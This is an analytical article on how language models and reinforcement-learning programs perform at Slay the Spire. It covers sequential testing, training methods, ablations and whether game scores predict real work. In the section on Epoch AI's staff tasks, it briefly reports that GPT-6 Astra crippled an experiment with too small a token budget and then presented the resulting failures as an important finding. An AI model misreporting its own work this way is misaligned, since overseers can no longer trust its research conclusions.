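Epoch AI originally planned to play 25 games. Because of the cost, it switched to a sequential test, a method from the statistician Abraham Wald. The test checks the results after each game and stops once they clearly favour one of two possible win rates, in this case 34.7% or 10%. Epoch AI fixed the new rules before any game had ended, so it couldn't choose rules that suited the results.

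The test measures how much more likely each result would be at one win rate than at the other. A win is 3.47 times as likely for a player who wins 34.7% of the time as for one who wins 10%. A loss is much weaker evidence, because both players usually lose. The better player loses 65.3% of games and the weaker one 90%, a ratio of about 0.73.

Multiplying these ratios over all the games gives the relative likelihood of the whole record. Adding their natural logarithms is easier. Each win then adds ln(3.47), or about 1.24, to a running score, and each loss subtracts about 0.32.

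Chen and Xie accepted a 5% risk of error in each direction, so the test stops once the record is at least 19 times as likely at one rate as at the other (95% is 19 times 5%). The natural logarithm of 19 is 2.94, so the test decides in favour of 34.7% if the score reaches 2.94 and in favour of 10% if it reaches −2.94.

| Record | Score | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 5 losses | −1.60 | The test continues |
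| 9 losses | −2.89 | The test continues |
| 10 losses | −3.21 | It stops in favour of 10% |
| 1 win, 14 losses | −3.25 | It stops in favour of 10% |
| 2 wins, 17 losses | −2.97 | It stops in favour of 10% |
| 3 wins, 2 losses | 3.09 | It stops in favour of 34.7% |
| 4 wins, 6 losses | 3.05 | It stops in favour of 34.7% |

A win counts almost as much as four losses, so a model can reach the higher verdict even if it loses more games than it wins.

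Astra lost its first ten games, which ended the test. It also lost an eleventh game that Chen and Xie had started. A player with a true win rate of 34.7% would lose ten games in a row only 1.4% of the time, while a player with a true win rate of 10% would do so 35% of the time.

The test only compares the two rates, so the verdict doesn't mean that Astra's true win rate in this test is 10%. A model with a true rate of 20% would get either verdict about equally often. From all 11 losses, Chen and Xie calculate that Astra's true rate is probably below 24%, the one-sided 95% upper limit.

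Astra still reached floor 34.5 on average and got to the final bosses in 5 of the 11 games. Chen and Xie's program for the sequel averaged floor 32.8 on the same seeds and won one game. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a much weaker language model, lost all 12 games it finished through the same interface, averaging floor 12.4.

Most of Astra's trouble may therefore have been at the end of the game. It reached the final bosses in 5 of 11 games and lost all five times. To win 35% of its runs while reaching the bosses that often, it would have had to beat both of them about three times out of four. Five games are too few to estimate how often it would usually win those fights.

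### What the losses say about Epoch AI's figure

Astra played under different conditions in the two tests, so its 11 losses don't show that Epoch AI's 34.7% win rate is wrong. But if Astra had the same chance of winning in both tests, it would lose 11 games in a row less than 1% of the time. It is more likely that some difference between the tests has a large effect on how well Astra plays.

If the wiki explains that difference, Astra's 35% depended heavily on facts about the sequel that it looked up while playing. Knowledge of the game would then matter a great deal, even though the model didn't need to have it from training. The text description already explained the cards, relics and effects in play, so Astra mainly lacked knowledge of what was coming that good players plan around, such as a boss's later moves or the cards it might find in the next act.

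Epoch AI's harness may give the model more memory of its run. If that explains the difference, the losses are weak evidence about prior knowledge.

Astra had the wiki in Chen and Xie's unverified trial with screenshots and still lost eight times, which is slight evidence that the wiki isn't the whole explanation.

The simplest way to find out would be to add the wiki to the text interface and repeat the test. This would probably cost a few hundred dollars, plus the cost of reading the wiki.

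The published data may already contain part of the answer. For the text games, Chen and Xie published every action along with Astra's notes and stated reasons, and replaying the actions reproduces the recorded results. Another researcher could count how often Astra was wrong about the boss's next move in the five losses to the final bosses.

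## Programs trained only to play the game

Two small programs win most of their runs at the highest difficulty. Amber Eye plays the Ironclad in the original game and won 90 of 100 runs at A20 with the Heart. AlphaDefect plays the sequel at A10 and wins 62% to 77% of its runs, depending on the character, or 68% to 80% when it searches ahead in the hardest fights. The best SpireClimb scores at those settings are 20% in the original game and 35% in the sequel.

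Both programs were trained through reinforcement learning, in which a program plays, receives rewards for good outcomes, and becomes more likely to repeat the moves that led to them. Neither can do anything except play this game.

### How Amber Eye learned

8e9f modelled Amber Eye, released in December 2026, on AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess, shogi and Go. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, but Slay the Spire has no opponent, so Amber Eye played the game over and over, starting with almost no knowledge of how it works.

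In a program of this kind, the neural network produces two things for any position. One is a probability for each legal move, which serves as a first guess at what to play. The other is a value, an estimate of how well the run will turn out. Training repeats four steps:

1. Before each move, the program runs a tree search. It tries promising moves in a simulation, then the moves that could follow them, and uses the network's value to score the positions where it stops.
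2. It plays the move that came out best, which is usually better than the network's first guess.
3. After the game, it adjusts the network. The move probabilities shift towards the search's choices, and the values shift towards what actually happened.
4. It plays more games with the improved network. The search now explores better moves and scores positions more accurately, so it produces better examples to learn from.

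The value is essential because a search can't look ahead to the end of a run. During a fight on floor 10, the Heart is still hundreds of decisions away.

Amber Eye can't see the seed or the state of the game's random number generator, so its search also has to average over possible draws. Suppose the network's estimated chance of winning the run is 62% after an attack and 60% after a block. The search tries the attack with many different draws. In a third of them, the next hand has no block card and the chance falls to 40%. In the rest, it is 66%. The average is 57%, so blocking is better.

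Amber Eye played about 13.8 million games in roughly a month on one desktop computer, or about five a second. A person who needed an hour per game would have to play for more than 1,500 years without a break to match that. In the test, Amber Eye searched 262,000 positions per move, and a game took 30 to 60 minutes. Training must have used a much smaller search, because at half an hour per game the computer would have finished only about 1,400 games in a month.

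Amber Eye won 90 of 100 runs, which gives a 95% interval of about 83% to 94% for its true win rate. Earlier programs for the original game were much weaker, even at A0, the easiest setting. *sts-rl-agent* won 14% of its A0 runs with the Ironclad. Bottled AI, which uses hand-written rules and a search in combat, wins 20% to 52% of A0 runs depending on the character, according to Chen and colleagues.

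### Rewards before the end of a run

A program that starts from nothing almost never wins, so a reward for winning alone would teach it very little at first. Developers therefore often add smaller rewards for progress, which they call reward shaping. 8e9f used it for Amber Eye, and Chen and colleagues give the exact rewards for AlphaDefect:

- 0.02 for each floor
- 0.1 for the first act's boss (0.5 for some characters)
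- 0.5 for the second act's boss
- 1.5 for the first of the two final bosses
- 4 for beating the second, which wins the run

A winning run earns about 7 points in total.

Shaped rewards can favour a program that never wins over one that sometimes does, though. A cautious program that always reaches the second final boss and loses to it would score about 3.1 points per run. Suppose a bolder program either dies on floor 20, for 0.5 points, or wins, for 7.1. It would have to win 39% of its runs to match the cautious program's average, and below that rate training would favour the cautious one.

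Late in the Defect's training, Chen and colleagues avoided this by changing the rewards so that the program earned points for floors and earlier bosses only if it won the run.

### AlphaDefect's single network

AlphaDefect has a separate network for each character, which makes every decision in a run, from choosing a path to playing a card. The network's input is a list of everything a player can see, including the enemies, cards and relics. The network scores each legal move, and without search the program plays the highest-scoring move.

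Chen and colleagues trained the networks with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard method that compares the result of each decision with the network's prediction. Suppose the network predicts it will earn 3.0 more points, takes a card, gets 0.02 for the next floor and then predicts 3.4 more. The choice turned out 0.02 + 3.4 − 3.0 = 0.42 points better than predicted, so PPO makes it more likely. Because the good result may have been luck, PPO also limits how much one update can change the network's choices. If the network had a 30% chance of taking that card, PPO stops rewarding increases beyond 36%, which is a fifth higher.

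Card picks are hard to learn from because many combat moves come between a pick and its effects. The method's usual form, at the setting Chen and colleagues chose, discounts a later result by 5% for each decision in between. Only about 15% of a Defect run's decisions are outside combat, so a result five such choices later is about 33 decisions away and would count for only 18% of its full value. For card picks and other choices outside combat, AlphaDefect counts only the choices outside combat when it applies the discount, so the same result counts for 77%. This seems sensible, but Chen and colleagues didn't test it separately.

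The training ran a few hundred copies of the game's own code at once, without the graphics, for a total of 5,000 to 10,000 decisions a second. Usually half of the copies played full runs and the rest practised single fights or the two final bosses, starting with decks and health saved from the program's own runs. Training all six networks took a total of 25 days and 14.2 billion decisions, not counting failed attempts and side experiments, and mostly used one consumer graphics card at a time.

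| Character | Game version | Training decisions | Win rate without search | Win rate with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect | 0.111.0 | 6.7 billion | 76.7% | 80.3% |
| Regent | 0.111.0 | 2.1 billion | 74.1% | 77.2% |
| Silent | 0.111.0 | 1.3 billion | 71.3% | 74.0% |
| Ironclad | 0.113.1 | 1.4 billion | 67.9% | 73.1% |
| Necrobinder | 0.113.1 | 1.4 billion | 63.1% | 67.6% |
| Fool | 0.113.1 | 1.3 billion | 62.2% | 68.0% |

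The Defect's total is high because Chen and colleagues were still developing the method while they trained its network. Each row covers 1,000 to 3,000 test runs. For some characters, they had used the same seeds to choose between versions of the network, which can inflate results. They retested those networks on new seeds, and the win rates without search stayed within two points of those in the table.

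### How much the search adds

AlphaDefect's search is much smaller than Amber Eye's. It runs only in combat, and only when the network gives its top-rated move a probability below 90%. For the Defect, the Regent and the Silent, it runs only against the two final bosses. It compares up to four moves by playing on for 12 decisions, at most 32 times in total, with different random draws, and scores the results with the network's value estimate. Each search therefore covers up to about 400 decisions, compared with 262,000 positions for Amber Eye.

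The search raised win rates by 3 to 6 percentage points. A version that could see the real draws in advance gained only about 3 points more, and running more simulations didn't help. Chen and colleagues suspect the network's value estimates limit the search, because looking a few moves further ahead doesn't correct a wrong estimate of how a boss fight is going.

They also tried four times to train the network to copy the choices its search made, but the gain didn't last. Chen and Xie tried something similar with their own networks and the search from another program, Spire Mentor. The retrained networks won 122 runs from saved positions before the final bosses, compared with 148 from the same positions before retraining. These failures are a little surprising, because learning from a search is the central idea of AlphaZero. One likely reason is that both teams added the search late, to networks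 that had learned to play without it, whereas an AlphaZero-style network learns from its search from the beginning.

### What happens without parts of the input

Chen and colleagues also ran ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system to see how much it matters. They took the Ironclad's network partway through training, after 0.60 billion decisions, and trained four versions of it for another 0.14 billion. Each version then played the same 1,000 test runs without search.

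| Version | Runs won | Runs that reached the third act |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 57.3% | 85% |
| No identities for cards, relics, enemies and other items | 0% | 31% |
| No calculated results of moves | 49.0% | 82% |
| No practice fights | 58.1% | 86% |

In the second version, the network still received numbers such as health and damage, but not which card or enemy they belonged to. It also won none of the 86,400 runs that Chen and colleagues used to track its progress. This makes sense because so much in the game depends on what a specific card or monster will do later.

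The third version lacked information that a player could work out from the screen, such as a card's damage after all bonuses or the health left after ending the turn. AlphaDefect normally gets this information from the game's code. Without it, the network at first lost almost every run, then recovered to about 8 points below the full version. Most of the remaining losses came in the third act.

Dropping the practice fights made no measurable difference, even though half of the copies had been running them. The fights may still have helped earlier in training.

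These tests don't show how a network would do if it had never had the missing information, because all four versions started from a network that had already learned to depend on its full input. Each version was also trained only once.

Chen and colleagues accidentally produced a milder version of the first result when they packaged the Regent's network incorrectly for a livestream. The mistake erased what the network had learned about individual cards and relics. It won 11 of 28 runs (39%) before the fix and 117 of 151 (77%) after. The faulty network probably did better than the Ironclad's because it still had some information about what each card does, but the runs also used different seeds.

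### The livestream check

A program can learn to exploit errors in the software it trains on and then fail in the real game. To test for this, Chen and colleagues had the networks for five of the six characters play the released game on a public livestream in November 2026. An add-on passed the state of the game to each network and carried out its moves, and no person made any decisions.

They used the win rates from the earlier tests to calculate how many wins to expect. For example, the Defect without search had won 76.7% of its test runs, so it was expected to win 100.5 of its 131 livestreamed runs, and it won 100. Over all 866 runs, the networks won 645, compared with an expected 642.5. The difference is 0.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −2.7 to +3.3.

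The results for single characters are less precise. The Silent won 9 more runs than expected out of 96, and the Fool won 8 fewer than expected out of 250.

The match is probably close because Chen and colleagues used the game's own code. They also tried a much faster copy of the combat rules, which agreed with the game on 98% to 99% of combat steps with random decks. A Defect run has about 680 combat decisions, so if 1% of steps went wrong independently, only about one run in 900 would match the real game throughout. In real final boss fights, the copy went wrong almost immediately, and they stopped using it.

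### Why a similar program wins 8%

Like AlphaDefect, Chen and Xie's programs use PPO, the game's own code and a small network for each character, and they restart some training runs from saved positions. They trained for about as long as most of AlphaDefect's networks, with roughly 1.0 to 1.8 billion decisions per character. Yet they win only 8% of their A10 runs, measured over 12,800 test runs across five characters.

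These programs play well at lower difficulty levels. Their average win rate is 80% at A0, 72% at A4 and 52% at A8, then drops to 23% at A9 and 8% at A10.

Chen and colleagues didn't run their program under Chen and Xie's conditions, so the cause of the gap isn't certain. Several differences could contribute:

- AlphaDefect's network receives the calculated results of each move, worth about 8 points in the ablation. Chen and Xie don't describe an equivalent in their input.
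- AlphaDefect's win rate often jumped after Chen and colleagues halved the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, and doubled the number of decisions behind each one. The Silent rose from 29% to 47% after one such change and from 53% to 63% after another. Part of this came from the extra training in between.
- Early in the Defect's training, sending runs to the learning program in short pieces instead of whole was followed by a rise from 12.6% to 29.4%. Again, the network had also had more training.
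- Chen and Xie's programs did much of their training below A10. More training at A10 later raised the Defect from 3.0% to 8.1%, and Chen and Xie found no other change that reliably helped.

The game version also differs, since Chen and Xie used an older one, 0.107.1. AlphaDefect's Defect network won about 77% of its runs on both 0.111.0 and 0.113.1, though it had never trained on 0.113.1. That suggests updates don't always change win rates much, but it doesn't show what would happen on 0.107.1.

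The special restarts in Chen and Xie's method probably don't explain the gap in either direction. The method chooses starting positions for them according to where the program has been losing. In a controlled test with 18 training runs at A0, this raised the Regent's win rate by 3.6 points compared with choosing starting positions evenly, and made no clear difference for the Silent.

AlphaDefect's high scores are also unlikely to come from one lucky training run. A repeat of the Silent's training in a separate copy of the game scored 69.3% in the real game, close to the original 71.3%. One of AlphaDefect's developers independently built another program for the Silent, which won more often than AlphaDefect.

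### Spire Mentor's two scores

Spire Mentor uses a trained network to make choices outside combat and a tree search to play the fights, usually with 8,000 simulations per decision. Its author reports an average A10 win rate of 14.0%, but it won 8.8% of its games when Chen and Xie ran it in their own version of the test.

| Character | Author's result | Chen and Xie's rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Ironclad | 27.2% | 16.8% |
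| Defect | 22.0% | 12.5% |
| Silent | 9.0% | 6.8% |
| Regent | 6.2% | 4.5% |
| Necrobinder | 5.6% | 3.5% |
| Average | 14.0% | 8.8% |

One reason is a bug in the software behind the author's results. The bug gave the program rewards after the first of the two final bosses, which made the second easier. The author has since fixed it.

The bug can't explain the whole difference, because a newer version of Spire Mentor's Ironclad program won 30.0% of 400 runs on the corrected software. Chen and Xie's rerun used the same number of simulations as that version but won only 16.8%. The rerun left out some extra search settings for the Ironclad, rebuilt the search from scratch before every move, and used Chen and Xie's own network for the card choices that come up during fights. Some of these changes may have weakened the program. So 14.0% is probably too high, and 8.8% may be too low.

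Chen and Xie's own programs did almost as well without any search (8.2%), so to find out whether the search was helping, Chen and Xie swapped parts of the two programs. One handled combat and the other handled everything else, over 400 runs for each combination. (Their Ironclad program here was an earlier version than the one in the 8.2% average.)

| Choices outside combat | Combat | Ironclad wins | Regent wins |
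|---|---|---|---|
| Spire Mentor | Spire Mentor's search | 67 | 18 |
| Spire Mentor | Trained network | 22 | 2 |
| Trained network | Spire Mentor's search | 52 | 70 |
| Trained network | Trained network | 41 | 55 |

The search raised the win rate by about three percentage points. With decks that the trained network had built, it won 122 of 800 runs and the network won 96. Spire Mentor's weak result with the Regent comes mostly from its choices outside combat, since the same search won 70 runs instead of 18 when the trained network made those choices.

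For the Ironclad, however, Spire Mentor's search did best with its own decks. Each program had learned to build decks that suited its own way of fighting. The trained network won only 24 of 800 runs with Spire Mentor's decks.

### Compared with language models

The specialised programs and the language models played under very different conditions, so only large differences between their scores mean much.

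| | Amber Eye | AlphaDefect | GPT-6 Astra on SpireClimb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate at the hardest setting | 90% | 68% to 80% with search | 17% on the original, 35% on the sequel |
| Practice | 13.8 million games | 1.3 to 6.7 billion decisions per character | None reported |
| Input | The state of the game, through an add-on | The state of the game and the calculated results of each move | Screenshots, plus the wiki in the sequel |
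| What it can play | The Ironclad in the original | Six characters in the sequel, each with its own network | Both games and many others |

On the sequel, AlphaDefect's average with search is 74% over the five characters that were in the game when Epoch AI tested it, about twice Astra's win rate. But Astra's 35% is far above the 8% and 14% of the other specialised programs, which played the same version of the game. When Ou and Chen published their results in October, a general-purpose model may well have been the best AI player of the sequel. AlphaDefect took the lead a few weeks later. (Astra's 11 losses in the text test complicate this, since Chen and Xie's program won one of the same 11 games.)

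The gap is wider in the original game. By the earlier formula, which assumes equal risk on every floor, GPT-6.1 Sol is about 15 times as likely to die on a given floor as Amber Eye. Amber Eye plays only the Ironclad, though, and might do worse with the other three characters.

Better access to the game could account for part of both gaps. The specialised programs can't misread a screenshot or click the wrong card, and AlphaDefect never has to add up damage. But the ablation suggests that this last advantage isn't decisive, since AlphaDefect's Ironclad network still won 49% of its runs without the calculated results when it was only partway through training.

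Thinking time doesn't explain the gaps either. AlphaDefect averages 71% over the same five characters without any search, so a player can do very well without calculating far ahead. Chen and Xie's networks have a similar design but are about a third the size of AlphaDefect's network for the Defect. They take about 25 milliseconds per decision on one processor core, or roughly 20 seconds for a winning run. Spire Mentor searches for three to five minutes per run. In the text test, Astra took a median of 13.7 seconds per decision and 2.2 hours per run.

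The most obvious advantage of the specialised programs is practice. AlphaDefect trained on the equivalent of 1.6 million to 8.4 million full runs per character, at about 800 decisions per run. People need far less practice. The sequel had been on sale for just over seven months when Epoch AI estimated that top players win 95% of their runs at A10. Someone playing ten runs a day since its release would have finished about 2,200. So language models shouldn't need millions of games to get much better, though they would probably have to learn from experience more like people do. In Epoch AI's test on Earthborne Rangers, frontier models didn't improve with practice.

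The specialised programs' skills are also very narrow. When Chen and colleagues had the Fool's network play as the Necrobinder, it lost all 192 runs and reached floor 17 on average, just past the first act. Dread, a harder mode in recent versions of the sequel, is difficult even for networks trained on it. The better of two such Defect networks wins 16.8% of its runs.

AI coding assistants built on language models, mainly Anthropic's Claude Code, wrote almost all of AlphaDefect's software and ran its training. One of the researchers chose the goals and experiments.

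## What the scores say about other abilities

Amber Eye and AlphaDefect are excellent at Slay the Spire but can't do anything else. Epoch AI tests general-purpose models because their skill at the game might come with skill at other tasks. Mantell and Stewart give three reasons to expect this. A model has to work through a huge tree of decisions, click the right things on the screen, and play for long stretches without help. They write that a model that does well may be better positioned for computer-based work because the game requires accurate clicking.

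Ou and Burnham (2026) make a similar case about a different game in *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice*. They argue that figuring something out from scratch is much the same in a game, a new job or a scientific problem.

### The tree, the long run and the mouse

A run with 750 decisions and five options at each can unfold in about 10^524 ways, but AlphaDefect's results without search show that a player doesn't have to work through many of them. A player mainly needs a good sense of which move is better in the current position, and AlphaDefect got that from billions of practice decisions.

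A language model has to get that sense from somewhere else, so its score could mean more, unless its developer trained it heavily on this game. Ou and Burnham think such training could plausibly improve play in games like these, but that AI companies probably haven't prioritized it.

GPT-6 Astra's results elsewhere also suggest that its skill extends beyond one game. *An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) describes how Astra won NetHack, a decades-old dungeon game with permanent death, after 37,140 game turns. It played through a text terminal, without a mouse. In January, earlier models had struggled with the game using a harness that Kenny built by hand. In September, Astra wrote its own harness, came close to winning on its first attempt and won on its third. Astra could consult the game's source code, so its win doesn't show that it can play an unfamiliar game, but the earlier models also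 knew NetHack's rules and still struggled.

A model's ability to play unaided for a long time is harder to judge from Slay the Spire, because the game always presents the next decision and a player who stops making progress soon dies. Minecraft has no such structure. Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes* reports on a 141-hour test in which Astra got further than any other AI system. After an exploding monster killed its character, Astra farmed potatoes for hours. A work project is more like Minecraft in this respect, since nothing forces a worker who has lost track of the goal to return to it.

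Clicking is the skill in the game most directly relevant to office work. Astra couldn't win 98% of its runs at A0 if it often misread the screen or clicked the wrong card. It also beat its predecessor on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating ordinary programs. But Slay the Spire has few controls, which a player uses hundreds of times per run. A model that can use them reliably may still have trouble navigating an unfamiliar accounting program.

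### Learning from experience

Epoch AI built a separate test, EBR-bench, to see whether models get better at a task with practice, as new employees usually do in their first weeks. The model plays the board game Earthborne Rangers repeatedly and can take notes.

The player explores a wilderness and pursues objectives, 21 of which count towards the score. Epoch AI uses only the first five in-game days, which take an experienced person two to four hours. Models play entirely through text, so weak vision shouldn't hold them back.

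The central difficulty is fatigue. Instead of losing health, the player loses cards from the top of a 24-card deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. Ou and Burnham report these averages:

| Player | Fatigue per round | Rounds in a day |
|---|---|---|
| Expert human | 0.6 | 15 |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | 7.7 |
| Random play | 3.5 | 5.3 |

The numbers fit a formula in which each round uses up one card plus the fatigue, so a day lasts 24 ÷ (1 + fatigue) rounds. The models had about half as much time as the expert to reach their objectives.

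In July 2026, Ou and Burnham found no improvement in GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Gemini 3.1 Pro over 30 playthroughs. The models were told that only the last fifth of their playthroughs would count, so they could have used the rest to experiment. But they tried only a few kinds of deck, even though the best deck might score twice as much as the worst. An experienced player's advice added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, although a more detailed guide later helped more.

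In Earthborne Rangers, models often chased objectives recklessly and took fatigue they could have avoided. Fujiwara reports the opposite mistake in Slay the Spire, where newer models died because they put safety first. The models weren't the same, so the comparison is imperfect, but it is a reason not to infer from one game that a model is generally cautious.

By October, Epoch AI had a more careful measure, the learning score, described in *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*. In one set of runs, the model gets eight practice playthroughs and then two that count. In another, it gets only the two that count. The learning score is the model's better scored result with practice minus its better scored result without. A model that reaches 14 objectives with practice and 9 without has a learning score of 5.

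In July, these scores were around zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained 5 objectives in one setting, and other frontier models had gained 2 to 3. So the July headline that AI doesn't get better at this game with practice no longer holds for the best models.

The smaller gains call for some caution. When a model's context fills up, the harness condenses the record of earlier play, and changing how soon this happens moved GPT-5.5's score by 13 percentage points. That is almost 3 objectives, as much as most of the learning scores. Generality Labs, which audited the benchmark in July, argued that the set-up for notes and memory makes the benchmark a weaker test of learning. The auditors found that models filled their notes with anecdotes and left contradictions in them. Epoch AI accepts that the test probably doesn't show the most that models could learn, but considers keeping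 good notes part of the skill.

People can learn the game well. Thirteen participants completed a study that let them play for up to 60 hours under nearly the same conditions as the models. The top human score so far is all 21 objectives.

### One overpowered card

GPT-6 Astra got many perfect scores at Earthborne Rangers by using a card that lets the player bypass much of the game's fatigue and travel. Epoch AI removed the card from the game on September 22.

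Astra had found a way to need much less fatigue management and route planning. Anyone who saw only the scores might have concluded instead that it had become an expert at both.

There is a good case that this was real skill, because the card was legal, the best human participant used it too, and earlier models had played it without seeing what it could do. Noticing that a rule makes most of the work unnecessary is valuable in many jobs. But it is a different ability from the one Epoch AI wanted to measure, and readers can't tell from a high score which of the two produced it. The ban made no significant difference to the scores of several other leading models that Epoch AI checked, so the trick had mattered only for Astra.

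Relying on one overly strong card is harder in Slay the Spire than in Earthborne Rangers, where players build their deck before they start and a model can take the best card every time. Slay the Spire players start with a fixed deck and choose new cards from random offers, so a model that wins 98% of its runs at A0 has to win with many different decks. The problem is more likely in the sequel, which is unfinished and whose studio is still weakening cards that turn out too strong. Comparing the decks in Astra's winning runs would show whether it relied on one of those cards.

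The other lesson of EBR-bench is about practice. Mantell and Stewart don't mention any practice runs in SpireClimb, or any notes that carry over from one run to the next. If each run starts fresh, the win rate measures how well a model plays without practice, but not how fast it would improve. If notes do carry over, the average win rate could hide a lot of learning. A model whose chance of winning rises steadily from 5% to 35% over its runs would average 20%, the same as a model that stays at 20% throughout.

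*hurtling through 2026*, a review of predictions about AI, draws the same distinction for the sequel. Its most ambitious prediction is that an AI will match the win rate of a top player with 50 hours of experience. The AI would have a similar amount of practice and a general-purpose harness, and its training data would contain no guides to the game. Astra's 35% on the sequel doesn't show whether this prediction has come true, because the model could look things up in the wiki and may have read guides in training.

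Astra learns some new games quickly. On ARC-AGI-3, whose small games come without instructions, ARC Prize found that Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on the levels it completed. But those games give quick feedback. In Slay the Spire, a player who takes the wrong card on floor 5 may see no sign of the mistake until the Heart, and even then may not know which card was wrong.

### Work at Epoch AI

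Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's work, which is much closer to the subject of the proxy argument. Six models each tried 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Mantell and Stewart write that each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background as a new employee would get, and one attempt without help.

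*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, each meeting 65% of the standards that Epoch AI sets for human work. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks where they had to use judgment or infer a pattern from examples.

Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style but still produced a chart too cluttered to read easily. Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models.

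Slay the Spire has no real equivalent of the second mistake, because a player who misunderstands why a run failed still knows that it failed. When doing research, Astra had to decide for itself whether the experiment had worked.

The 65% gives partial credit, so it isn't comparable to a win rate. If a task had ten requirements and a model met each one 65% of the time, independently of the others, it would get the whole task right only 1.3% of the time. In SpireClimb, Astra survives about 96% of floors at A20, which would look nearly perfect as a score, but it wins only 17% of its runs.

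A task can also be hard for models even when success is clearly measurable. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked models to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent human paper that the models had not seen. The models could run experiments and measure the results, using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. At best, they achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement. Unlike a Slay the Spire player, who chooses from the moves the game offers, these models had to come up with the techniques to try.

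People who find the game a useful proxy can reply that it was never meant to cover all of this. A proxy can be useful if it rises as models become better at work, even if it reaches 98% long before they can do a whole job. Some of that work is already changing hands. Hong and colleagues removed a basic charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch AI now partly automates it. (Removing such tasks also keeps the average score down, so 65% somewhat understates how much of the original work models can do.)

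The November results weaken this reply. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, again tested six models, and none met the standard for employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's index of general capability. Under the ten-requirement assumption, a model that averages 82% would complete a task flawlessly 14% of the time, ten times as often as one that averages 65%. Epoch AI's index combines dozens of benchmarks and still misses this difference, so scores on one card game are unlikely to be a better guide to differences like it.

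### Building the game and playing it

Slay the Spire has also been used as a programming task. In early 2026, a researcher at METR asked Claude Opus 4.6 to recreate the game to run in a text terminal. The specification covered only one character and left out the unlockable content. The researcher had expected the task to be far beyond current models.

The model had internet access and used about 26 million tokens, costing roughly $20. The researcher played the result for about two hours and found it mostly playable. Writing a program of that quality by hand would have taken the researcher an estimated two to eight weeks, though some colleagues thought it could be done faster.

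Some of the faults were easy to find. The map didn't show clearly which rooms connected, many events were missing, and the shop would remove two cards in one visit instead of one. Others took some knowledge of the game to notice. For example, Time Eater, a boss that should end the player's turn after every twelve cards, never did.

On July 27, METR added that it had found further moderate problems on closer inspection, most of which only an experienced player or someone checking carefully would notice. The researcher's general impression is that models' work often looks good at first and worse the longer one examines it, while one learns more from a first look at a person's work.

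In March, the same model lost every run it finished in *Claude Plays Slay the Spire 2*. The two tests aren't equally hard, since the sequel was new and the original wasn't, but they also call on different abilities. For example, a model programming the card Demon Form needs to know that it adds 2 Strength a turn, while playing the card well requires knowing whether the deck can survive long enough for the Strength to matter.

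The programming result supports the idea that models can do long, complicated work around a game they know well. It also supports the worry that a model that plays very well may still hand over work with hidden faults. A player who misunderstands a boss usually dies, so SpireClimb exposes errors that matter to the result without anyone having to look for them. But a broken boss in a program can go unnoticed for months, and much paid work is like the program in that someone has to check it.

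### SpireClimb and the capability index

Comparing models' win rates with their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many other tests, is one way to find out how closely skill at the game is related to other abilities. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 tests that feed into the index, including OSWorld 2.0, Chess Puzzles and EBR-bench, but not SpireClimb.

Mantell and Stewart don't report a correlation between SpireClimb and the index. They do give index scores from October for several leading models:

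| Model | Index score | Win rate at A20 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 169 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 169 | Not given |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 168 | 20% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 166 | Not given |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 166 | Not given |

Two exact win rates are too few for a meaningful correlation, because any two points give a perfectly positive or perfectly negative one. Here it is negative because GPT-6.1 Sol has the lower index score and the higher win rate, but the difference in win rates could easily be due to chance.

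The other models in SpireClimb are more informative, even without exact figures, because they won almost none of their A20 runs. Fable 5.1 tied with Astra on Epoch AI's work tasks in October, and both score 62 on the coding agent index from Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking firm. If Fable 5.1 was one of the other models in SpireClimb and won 1% of its runs, the 3-point gap between the two on the Epoch Capabilities Index would correspond to win rates of 1% and 17% in the game.

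That is possible if the game is very sensitive to general ability. Epoch AI relates the index to each benchmark through an S-shaped curve, and on a steep curve a small gain in the index brings a large gain in the score. But a curve steep enough to rise from 1% at 166 to 17% at 169 would reach 97% at 174, which is what Claude Fable 5.2 scored in November. Fable 5.2 would then beat top human players at the hardest setting. (The estimate is rough, partly because Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a change to the index's method on November 4.)

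Alternatively, A20 win rates may depend on something the index doesn't capture well. Both models that win a fair share of those runs come from OpenAI. They may have learned something that helps in this game, or SpireClimb's harness may suit them better. Overall scores hide such differences. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee found that Astra led Fable 5.1 by 2 points on the index overall but trailed it by 3 on software engineering.

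Models have improved at almost everything over the past year, so scores on nearly any two benchmarks that newer models do better on will be correlated. A correlation across models from different months would therefore be easy to misread, and comparing models released at about the same time would be more informative. Epoch AI already publishes a chart of EBR-bench scores against the index, which shows which models play better or worse than their general ability predicts. The same chart for SpireClimb, with Fable 5.2 on it, would show whether the steep curve is right.
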